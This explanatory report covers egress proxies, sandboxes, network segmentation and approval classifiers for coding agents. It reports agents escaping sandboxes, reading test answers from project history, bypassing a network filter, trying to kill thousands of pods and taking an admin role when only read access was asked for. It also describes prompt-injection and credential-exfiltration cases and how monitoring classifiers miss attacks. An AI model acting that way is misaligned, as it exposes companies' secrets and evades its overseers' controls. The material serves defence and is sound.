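# Egress control and network segmentation for coding agents in ordinary companies

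## What is a coding agent, and what can it reach inside a company?

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call services to finish a software task. A developer can ask one to repair a failing test or upgrade a library, and do other work while it runs. An ops agent is the same kind of program used on running systems, such as servers, databases and deployments. Either one needs access to be useful, and on a developer's machine it usually has the same access as the person who started it.

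Two techniques that long predate language models can narrow this access. Egress control limits the connections that may leave a machine or network. Network segmentation divides a network so that a machine in one part cannot freely reach the others. Security teams adopted both to guard against intruders and malicious software. They are also useful for coding agents, which run commands that nobody wrote or reviewed beforehand on machines that hold a company's code and keys.

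In this report, an ordinary company is an organisation that uses agents built by others and does not train or test frontier models, such as a retailer, a hospital or a forty-person software firm. It can decide where the agent runs, which files and credentials the agent can reach, and where it may connect, but it cannot retrain the model. Most of the detailed public accounts come from firms that build and sell agents or the platforms that agents run on. Those firms know the technology well, but they also have security engineers that a forty-person firm lacks.

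### The working loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. The program around it, called the harness, runs the model's commands and applies permissions. The AI company Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as "the harness" and Claude as "the model inside it."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests an action, such as listing the files in a folder. In that case the harness performs the action, appends the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model for its next response. One turn can include hundreds of these requests.

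Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a developer who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and rerun the tests. Each step depends on the output of the previous one, so neither the developer nor the security team can list every command in advance.

The harness can inspect a command before running it, but it cannot see any further programs the command starts, as NVIDIA points out in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Coding work consists largely of commands that start other programs. The harness usually runs on the developer's machine and the model in the vendor's data centre, so whatever the agent reads is sent there with the next request. That connection can't simply be closed, because the agent needs the model to work.

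### What an agent on a laptop inherits

A program normally runs with the permissions of the user who launched it. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex "can do everything the user can do" unless something restrains it. Anthropic describes Claude Code similarly: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

That covers a lot on a typical developer's laptop. The project folder holds the source code and its history, and often a small settings file with passwords for outside services. The home directory that contains it also holds other programs' keys, such as SSH keys that open remote servers or credentials for the company's Amazon cloud account. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, describes such secrets as common in developer environments and adds that programs inside a sandbox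 often inherit them even when the task requires none of them.

Environment variables, the named values that a command-line session passes to every program it starts, are easier to overlook. Many developers keep access keys in them for convenience. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains that any command the agent launches receives a copy of those keys, even if the agent never looks at them.

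An agent can also use the developer's logged-in sessions. The command-line clients for GitHub, cloud providers and many databases remember a login, so commands an agent runs through them are sent under the developer's name. The server can't easily tell whether the developer or the agent ran them.

In the office, or over a VPN (an encrypted link that places a remote machine on the internal network), the laptop can often also open test databases, internal documentation and administration pages that outsiders cannot reach. Some of those services apply few checks to machines already on the internal network. The laptop can also connect to the internet, both to download software packages and to send data out.

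Vendors restrict different parts of this access. According to Wiesen, Codex can by default read files almost anywhere but write only in the project folder, and it cannot reach any internet address until the user asks for access. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off until someone turns it on, and without it the operating system limits those commands only by the user's own permissions. Anthropic states that even a sandboxed command can by default read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Claude Code also has a separate permission system, in which a person or a second model reviews many actions before they run.

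### The same agent on other machines

A vendor's cloud machine starts out with much less on it. OpenAI runs Codex cloud tasks in isolated containers that have no access to the user's own computer. Setup scripts with full internet access first install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets used during setup before the agent takes over. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that the agent has no internet access unless the customer has enabled it. Anthropic gives each cloud session its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. By default, the session's network reaches only common package registries and other approved domains. The developer's GitHub credentials stay on Anthropic's servers, where an intermediary attaches them to outgoing requests.

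Moving an agent to the cloud does not by itself stop it from sending data out. Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, also isolates its cloud agents in virtual machines, but it leaves internet access on by default and runs every terminal command without asking. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns that an attacker could trick such an agent into uploading code to a malicious website. Customers can restrict the destinations, but they can also build a tunnel from the cloud machine to a private database, which puts the agent back on the company's internal network. Anthropic notes that a company hosting Claude Code's cloud sessions on its own infrastructure is responsible for isolating them.

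A coding agent can also run on a build server, which compiles and tests a project whenever somebody changes the code, and often publishes the result. In GitHub Actions, a widely used build service, everything in a job shares the same level of trust by default. GitHub acknowledges in *Under the hood* (2026) that an agent placed there can therefore read authentication secrets and contact arbitrary hosts. Shared trust suits a fixed script that does the same thing on every run, but an agent chooses its next command after reading bug reports and web pages, usually with nobody watching. GitHub runs its own agent product in a separate container behind a firewall.

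Ops agents work closest to customers. Microsoft's *User roles* says that Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses faults in cloud systems, can "take actions on production infrastructure, and access sensitive data". According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, each agent has its own identity, and the customer grants that identity read-only or privileged roles over chosen groups of resources. If an agent with read-only roles needs to change something, it asks for temporary extra rights and then acts on a user's behalf. Because the agent has its own identity, an administrator can still narrow its standing rights without changing anyone's account, which makes an ops agent easier to confine in this respect than a laptop agent.

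A coding agent on a vendor's machine can usually reach little beyond the project's code. On a laptop, it can reach the widest range of company resources. A build or operations server may hold only a few secrets, but some of them may let an agent change what customers see.

### The vocabulary of limits

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can read, write and connect to. If a retailer asks an agent to upgrade a library in its web shop, the sandbox might give the agent access to the shop's code but not to the rest of the home directory. The same limits would apply to every program the agent starts.

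The retailer could limit network access with an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) containing only the registry that supplies the library and the service that runs the model. A default-deny rule blocks everything else. If the retailer forgets a destination, the upgrade fails and someone complains, which is better than discovering the omission through a leak. Segmentation protects the retailer's other systems by removing routes to them, so a machine used for upgrading libraries cannot reach payroll.

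An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage or disclose if it made a mistake or someone misled it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better models and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown because companies keep granting agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The harness can't undo everything an agent does. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

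### Where harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the dangers by origin. One category is user misuse, in which the user maliciously or carelessly directs the agent to do something harmful. They might tell it to bypass a check they find annoying or run a destructive command they do not understand.

Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody requested. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions. OpenAI reported a similar case, cited in *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), in which a research agent reached an outside chatbot by a path its network filter did not cover. The deletion at the software company PocketOS, described later with the other incidents, shows that an agent can harm an ordinary company without any attacker.

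The remaining category is outside attackers. Some attack the harness or its supporting software in conventional ways. Others use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material an agent reads to make it act for someone other than its user.

In a mild example from OpenAI, a developer asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue, a bug report that any stranger can file if the project is public. The person who filed it says a script produces an error and asks the reader to run it and supply the output. The script sends the project's latest commit message, a short note about the most recent change, to an outside address. Leaking that note does the company almost no harm, but a script could send out a password in the same way.

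The trick works because the model receives the developer's request and the stranger's bug report as one sequence of text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, argues that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. Models have since become harder to fool. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with automatic review of actions switched on. Willison says in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that he would like to believe the problem is solved but wants more independent confirmation.

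In practice the categories overlap. During an exercise in February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An outsider had written the instruction, but an honest user had entered it, so a safeguard that checks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in such a case, meaning egress controls that block the transmission and file limits that keep the agent from reading the credentials.

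### How the dangers combine

That exercise had all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Theft of this kind needs all three. A hostile bug report achieves little if the agent has no secrets to read, and an attacker can't use a stolen key if the agent has no way to send it out.

Coding work tends to require all of them, so even Codex, which starts with internet access off, lets the user turn it on. Ghosh points out that an agent needs the network to fetch packages and contact its model, and often needs credentials too. Untrusted text is even harder to avoid, since other people write most package documentation, error messages and bug reports. Willison therefore recommends cutting off outbound communication, because that restriction reduces the system's usefulness least. Each available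 limit blocks a different step in an attack, but none removes all the risk.

| Limit | What it cuts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Egress control with an allowlist | The route to an attacker's own server | Data sent through a permitted service |
| Limits on which files commands can read | Access to keys elsewhere on the machine | Keys inside the project folder |
| Secrets held outside the sandbox | Theft of the key itself | Harmful use of the key during the task |
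| Network segmentation | The route to other internal systems | Everything on the agent's own segment |
| Restrictions on what the agent reads | Much of the hostile text | Hostile text in an approved source |

Anthropic missed the risk in the top row with its desktop agent, Claude Cowork. The agent's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside party showed that hidden instructions could send a user's files through that service to somebody else's account, even though the filter worked as designed. Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as granting access to everything the destination can do.

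NVIDIA treats egress control as mandatory, along with blocking writes outside the project folder and changes to the agent's own configuration. It only recommends limiting which files the agent can read and keeping secrets away from it. That ranking is reasonable for theft by prompt injection, because a blocked connection protects every secret on the machine, including those nobody remembered to hide. Egress control helps much less against destruction. An ops agent has to reach the production database it maintains, so the database is on the allowlist, and the permissions on the agent's credential determine whether it can delete the database.

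## Can approval prompts, written rules and model training replace technical limits?

Sandboxes and allowlists take time to set up and maintain. A firm without security engineers may prefer safeguards that take less work, such as having a person approve each risky action, giving the agent written rules, or trusting the vendor's training and automatic checks.

### Approval prompts

Claude Code originally let the agent read files without asking, but the user had to approve each file change, shell command or use of the network. Most developers can judge these requests, but within weeks many had stopped reading them carefully, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, gave a figure of 97%.

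A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in somebody else's test environment, so engineers protecting their own company's database may well do better.

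Many users also switch off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules covered any Python or Node script, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic expects this supervision to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

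A sandbox makes approval more workable. Anthropic's sandbox cut prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within its limits need no permission. However, some of the remaining prompts are requests to run a command outside the sandbox, and a tired user who approves one loses the sandbox's protection for that command.

### Automatic approval

Anthropic's main response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

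Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure. Reading a file needs no review. Editing one inside the project folder doesn't either, because the developer can inspect the edit through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. It makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about whatever it flagged. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4%.

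The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and withholds the material the agent has read because it can contain injected instructions. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about suspicious passages. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user.

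Anthropic has evaluated the classifier on its own data and on the commands from the tester study. It also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier.

| Test set | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
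| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |

The common claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds its instructions, comes from the top row. That row is the closest of the four to ordinary work, but it rests on about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Apollo's figure may make the classifier look better than it is, because Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while improving the classifier.

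In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

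Auto mode does much better than an inattentive person. In the tester study, it blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that it allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people who choose different modes may also do different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

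### Training against prompt injection

Vendors also train the model to ignore instructions hidden in what it reads. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the attack after each failure, the success rate was 5 to 6%. The higher figure matters more for a company with a public project, because anyone can file one bug report after another and a single success may be enough.

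Newer models resist attacks better. Adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5, as summarised by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The July 2026 test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded covered Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, all in auto mode. Without automatic review, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of that resistance comes from the models themselves. In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% without it, although OpenAI has since updated the review feature.

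The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but repeating the same scenarios gives less assurance. The testers had also optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, so the result does not show how well the newer models would resist an attacker who adapts to them. A company that buys its agent cannot check this for itself, and its protection can change whenever it switches model or vendor.

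### When the user gives the harmful instruction

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done so too. A classifier that checks for the user's consent would have found it in this exercise. Ignoring the user's messages would not solve the problem. Anthropic tried a classifier that received only the agent's commands, and it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

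Anthropic has since narrowed this gap. Auto mode's classifier should now never approve certain actions, whatever the user says, including sending code or secrets to an outside address. That rule fits the February case, but Anthropic has not reported rerunning the exercise with it in place. The classifier must still detect that an action would send code or secrets out. A user can also leave auto mode, and an email that persuades somebody to paste a prompt might persuade them to do that too. An egress rule set by an administrator does not depend on a decision by the classifier or the employee.

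After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt could now act as a prompt injection on those agents, so the team added a marker to the thread that would show whether any agent had picked it up.

### Written rules

A rules file contains plain-language instructions that the harness gives to the model along with the task. It is often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A team can add a rule such as "never commit secrets" in seconds, but gets no indication of whether the tool will enforce it or only show it to the model.

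The coding tool usually does not enforce written security rules. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. The controls fully covered only about 4 to 16% of the rules, depending on how strictly the match was judged. For example, a permission setting can block one named command, but no built-in setting can inspect a commit for secrets. A company would therefore need additional software to fully enforce most of the rules. Without it, they depend on the model's interpretation.

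Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested how agents respond to such a file, and published the hypotheses and analysis code before the first run. Four agents worked on small programming projects with no rules file, with a 278-word rules file, or with a neutral file of similar length. Three of them (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) also faced four temptations:

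- a refused request, with a forbidden older route that would have worked
- an expired token, with a more powerful token and a destructive command within reach
- a planted instruction to send a token to another address
- a recommendation to install an invented software package

For these tests, the rules file included an extra rule forbidding the act being tested. Dhuri turned off the vendors' permission prompts to isolate the file's effect. For the first three temptations, which involved web requests, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests without using a model.

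For the main comparison, Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the rules file, first without the gate and then behind it. A scripting error meant both groups ran only behind the gate, so the study cannot show whether the file reduces successful violations at those three boundaries. The agents attempted a forbidden request in three of 45 runs without the file and two of 45 with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all. The package test had no gate, but no agent installed the package in either group. Each group had 15 runs per temptation, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set for a verdict.

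One result suggests that the file did influence behaviour. In all five runs of the destructive-command test without it, OpenCode used a token it had found. With the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate had to stop one attempt. In ordinary coding work, the file lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because Codex applied a rule about repeated requests to parts of the program where the task had not called for it. The other three agents read the rule more loosely and scored about as well as before. Dhuri tested one file on very small programs and scored the agents' messages alone, so these figures are weak evidence about a typical company's project.

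Other research suggests that written rules have more effect. Yan cites a finding that agents never exceeded their assigned scope when a single sentence stated it, but did so in 17.1% of cases when researchers removed that sentence. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a tool that raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3% by turning written rules into checks outside the model. Clear instructions are worth writing, but a company should not rely on them to protect its customer database when an agent may break them a third of the time.

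### Harm that technical limits permit

Approval prompts, written rules and model training matter most where a technical limit is missing or has to allow the agent's action. Anthropic says that security depends more on the model's own defences when no sandbox is available. Even a well-configured sandbox must let the agent change the project it is working on.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases of damage inside the permitted area. In one, a user asked for a deployment with a particular tool, which also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, a requested database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both because each command was exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers' system runs the command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of its effects. It blocked both commands, and the agent found a safe way to finish each task.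 The typical decision took 3.2 seconds, and the whole process cost about two cents per task.

Review can also catch an agent that misuses legitimate access. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An egress filter probably wouldn't have stopped either action, because the agent needed to reach those systems for its work.

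For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions. People seem to pay more attention when reviewing a whole plan than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but a company could still use the plan review to ask which systems the agent will change and whether anyone can reverse the result.

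## How is an agent's outbound network traffic restricted?

The agent's sandbox usually has no direct route to the network. It can only reach an egress proxy, which forwards requests to hosts on an allowlist and refuses all others.

### Closing every route but one

The easiest step is to set the environment variables that tell programs where the proxy is. Most command-line tools read these variables and send their web requests to that address. simedw (2026), an engineer at the AI company V7, points out in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* that this is only a convention. A few lines of code can open a connection directly, bypassing the proxy.

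The operating system or a firewall therefore has to block every route except the proxy. On Linux, the sandbox for Anthropic's Claude Code runs each command in a separate network namespace, a private set of network settings with no connection to the real network. On a Mac, the sandbox uses Apple's Seatbelt framework to block every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox.

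Containers need more work. In an early attempt, simedw put the agent's container on an internal Docker network with no route to the outside, and connected only the proxy to both that network and the internet. But Docker still answered name lookups, the agent could try to reach other services on the same network or the host machine, and the firewall's rules for IPv4 (the older internet addressing system) did not cover IPv6. In the production version, each agent run gets its own network segment, with IPv6 turned off and a firewall that allows traffic only to the proxy's address and port. The proxy variables remain so that tools work without extra configuration, but security no longer depends on them.

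### Two requests through the proxy

Suppose the retailer's agent runs npm, a common package installer, to download a newer library for the web shop. npm reads the proxy's address from its environment and requests an encrypted connection to npm's public registry. That request names the host but not the package. The proxy finds the host on the allowlist, looks up its IP address, checks that it is acceptable and opens the connection. npm and the registry then set up encryption keys, and the proxy relays data that it cannot read. The package arrives much as it would without a proxy.

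Suppose hidden text in the library's documentation leads the agent to try to upload the shop's settings file, including passwords, to an attacker's server. The upload program requests an encrypted connection to that server through the proxy. The server isn't on the proxy's list of allowed hosts, so the proxy returns a 403, the standard web response for a refused request, without contacting the server. The program sends the file only after a connection opens, so it never sends the passwords.

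If the program tries to connect directly instead, it gets an error such as "Network is unreachable". When a build breaks, a 403 from the proxy usually means that the allowlist is missing a host, while an unreachable network suggests that the tool does not use the proxy. Anthropic warns that most database drivers and plain SSH cannot connect from Claude Code's sandbox, even to a permitted host, because they do not use the proxy.

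Claude Code also includes the refused host's name in the command's result. The agent may then ask to run the command outside the sandbox, unless an administrator has disabled that option.

### What each kind of filter can check

A firewall that filters by IP address checks only the address and port of a connection. It works with any protocol and needs no changes to the programs in the sandbox. However, a rule that admits one site may admit many others, because many unrelated sites share addresses. Vercel, a cloud company that offers sandboxes for AI-written code, notes that a handful of addresses can serve thousands of domains. Addresses also change. ccvm, an open-source virtual machine for running agents, looks up each permitted name at launch and allows only the addresses it gets back, so an agent can lose access to a service that changes address during a long session.

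Vercel filters by host name instead. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the program normally sends the host name in plain text, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). Vercel's firewall reads that field and rejects connections to unlisted hosts before the program can send any data. Vercel chose this method because web proxies break connections to databases such as Redis and Postgres. Connections that do not use TLS still need address rules.

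A proxy that reads only the connection request, as in the two examples above, gets the host name and port. It can run on long-established software and needs no special certificates, but programs have to support it. With both this method and SNI filtering, the sandboxed program supplies the host name that the filter checks. Anthropic warns that code could exploit this to reach hosts that aren't on the list, and recommends a decrypting proxy to companies that need a stronger guarantee.

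A decrypting proxy presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, and encrypts it again for the destination. It can allow or block requests based on the exact page, the account and the contents. For example, simedw's proxy can let an agent read public code repositories while blocking writes to private ones. It can also add credentials to requests, so the real keys never enter the sandbox.

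Certificates account for much of the extra work. Every program has to trust the proxy's certificate, and programming languages store their trusted certificates in different places, so simedw sets five separate variables. If one is missing, a program reports an error, and the agent may respond by turning off certificate checks. That change can end up in the code it writes. Some programs accept only particular certificates and reject the proxy's even when everything else is correct. The V7 proxy also needed changes to detect dead connections within seconds, because Linux can take about two hours by default.

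| Filter | What it can check | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Address and port | Which site at a shared address | Keeping addresses current |
| Host name in the TLS handshake | The name the program states | Page, account and contents | Separate rules for traffic without TLS |
| Proxy connection request | The requested name and port | Page, account and contents | Tools that cannot use a proxy |
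| Decryption | The whole web request | Traffic that is not web traffic | Certificates and incompatible programs |

These methods work best together. A firewall forces traffic through the proxy, and the proxy applies the more detailed rules. A small company can reasonably start with a proxy that reads connection requests and add decryption only for services where the rules depend on the account or the type of request.

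### Why name lookups need their own rule

Before connecting to a site, a program normally looks up the site's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup is an outbound message, which other servers may forward to a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive small amounts of data through lookups, even if the firewall blocks every ordinary connection.

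In simedw's design, the sandbox has no DNS. A local file supplies the proxy's address, the firewall drops any DNS lookups, and the proxy resolves the names of outside hosts. Some tools need an extra setting to leave name resolution to the proxy.

A permitted domain name can also lead to an unsafe address, because whoever controls the name chooses the address it resolves to. That might be the address of a machine on the company's internal network, or the one from which a cloud server gets its temporary credentials. The V7 proxy refuses private and local addresses, and it connects only to the exact address it checked, so a later lookup cannot substitute another.

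The built-in proxies in coding tools differ on whether an allowed name may lead to a private address. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's proxy blocks a name that leads to a private address even if the name is on the allowlist. OpenAI describes the check as best-effort and advises companies worried about hostile DNS to enforce egress rules at a lower layer as well. Anthropic's proxy refuses names that lead only to local addresses, including the cloud credential address, but lets a permitted name lead to a private company network. This suits a company with an internal package server, but a careless allowlist entry can open a path to an internal system, which network segmentation would have to block.

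### A setup that one developer built

*I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes a complete setup by a developer at INNOQ, a technology consultancy. The developer normally avoids Linux configuration and networking, so the account gives some idea of what a small firm could manage. But INNOQ's security experts reviewed the approach, and many small firms have no one who can do that.

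The agents run in a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. The developer first considered approving individual IP addresses, but could not tell which sites they belonged to. Decrypting the traffic would have meant installing a certificate in every trust store. The developer settled on Squid, a long-established proxy, and installed it on the Mac, outside the virtual machine. Squid accepts only requests for encrypted connections on the standard port to hosts listed in a text file.

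Inside the virtual machine, environment variables direct most tools to Squid. Gradle, which builds Java software, needed its own settings. The developer then used nftables, a Linux firewall, to drop outbound traffic by default. The exceptions are Squid, DNS, traffic within the virtual machine, and local Docker containers that the project's tests need. To check the result, the developer turned off the proxy variables and confirmed that a direct request failed.

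The sandbox's firewall rules disappeared when the virtual machine restarted, and making them permanent interfered with Docker, which adds its own firewall rules that must load first. The developer wrote a small service that loads the sandbox's rules after Docker starts. If loading fails, a flashing warning appears at the command prompt. A colleague suggested cutting off the network in that case, but this made the virtual machine unusable because the developer also connects to it over the network. A failure therefore leaves the agents with open internet access until somebody notices the warning.

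The setup has two other weaknesses. DNS remains open, and the developer acknowledges that data could leak through it and plans to tighten the rule. The firewall runs inside the machine it restricts, so an agent that gained administrator rights could remove it and bypass Squid. INNOQ stresses that only the administrator account should be able to change the firewall's files.

The allowlist has 12 entries, including package registries for Gradle and npm, and the developer has rarely needed to change it. Squid logs every refusal, so when a task fails, the developer can see what is missing from the list. The list can stay short because the agents don't search the web. For research, the developer uses a browser-based chatbot that has very little access to data. With these limits in place, the developer now runs coding agents without approval prompts.

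Anyone copying this setup should test it regularly, because a faulty block can look the same as a working one. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* reports that one Linux setting was supposed to cut off the network but let everything through. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve coding agents under security restrictions, with automated checks before each run. These confirmed that forbidden connections and several attempts to get around the rules failed, and that permitted operations still worked. If a required check failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and started again. A small company could schedule a simpler script that tries one permitted host and one forbidden host, both through the proxy and directly.

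### The laptop, the virtual machine and the company gateway

A coding tool's own sandbox is the easiest place to enforce egress rules, because the tool can apply them to the agent's commands without restricting the developer's browser. Administrators can also set the rules centrally. OpenAI applies a central policy to its own staff's use of Codex that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

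Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands but does not cover everything the tool does. The web-fetching feature follows separate permission rules, and add-on servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) also run outside the sandbox. A company that pre-approves domains for shell commands may wrongly assume that the list governs all of the agent's traffic. For companies that want one boundary around everything, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine.

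Network rules are harder for an agent to disable when they are enforced outside its virtual machine or container. The V7 firewall runs on the host, where an agent inside the container cannot change it. INNOQ's proxy runs outside the virtual machine, but the firewall that forces traffic through it runs inside. Anthropic's Cowork has isolation mechanisms both inside and outside. Two of its six main mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they would still work if the agent gained full control inside.

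A company gateway is the proxy or firewall through which traffic leaves the company's network. An agent with full control of a laptop cannot change the gateway's rules. However, the gateway usually cannot distinguish the agent's traffic from the developer's, since both come from the same machine and often the same account, so the same rules have to apply to both. Allowing only 12 sites would stop the developer from doing ordinary work, so the rules have to be looser than that. They also do not apply to a laptop at home unless its traffic goes through the company's VPN.

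Companies can combine an agent's own allowlist with a corporate proxy. Claude Code checks its allowlist first, then sends permitted traffic through the proxy. *Securing Codex CLI* (2026) explains that Codex can do the same. If the proxy decrypts traffic, the laptop has to trust its certificate. Claude Code makes this easier by accepting the operating system's certificates by default.

When a corporate proxy looks up domain names, Claude Code skips its own check for local addresses, so the corporate proxy has to perform it. A company can also replace Claude Code's built-in proxy with another one on the same machine. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's domain lists and network prompts then stop applying to traffic sent to the replacement, which has to do all the filtering.

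Customers may be able to set egress rules for agents that run on a vendor's platform. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes such a policy for agents hosted on Microsoft Foundry. An administrator first runs it in audit mode to observe the agent's calls, then switches to enforcement. Starting with observation would help with any of these setups, because few teams can list every host their builds contact. Someone should still review the record before turning it into an allowlist, since it may include destinations the agent never needed.

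### What an allowlist entry permits

Allowing an agent to reach a destination also allows it to use the functions available there, as Anthropic learned from Cowork. Cowork's allowlist has to include Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude. The API also stores uploaded files for anyone with an account. The proxy checked only the destination, so it would allow an upload to an attacker's account.

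A shorter allowlist could not have prevented this. Anthropic instead added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those with the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

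Anthropic also reports that the standard isolation software it used held up, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. The fix relies on custom software too. A company without security engineers would do better to configure an established proxy than to write its own.

Code hosts create the same problem for almost every company that develops software. An agent may need GitHub to fetch the company's code, but Docker warns in its sandbox documentation that allowing GitHub's domain also allows all the user-generated content there. Some of that content could contain hostile instructions. Anyone with an account can also upload material to GitHub, which makes it a possible destination for stolen data. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, by the security company Formal, gives GitHub's snippet-sharing service as an example of a route that a domain filter leaves open.

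A decrypting proxy can limit an agent to the company's own repositories, or to reading only. Filtering only by the type of web request is cruder. Codex's proxy can do this, according to *Securing Codex CLI*, but Git uses the same type of request to fetch code as to send it, so a strict rule can block ordinary downloads. A request that only reads a page can also carry data out in its URL.

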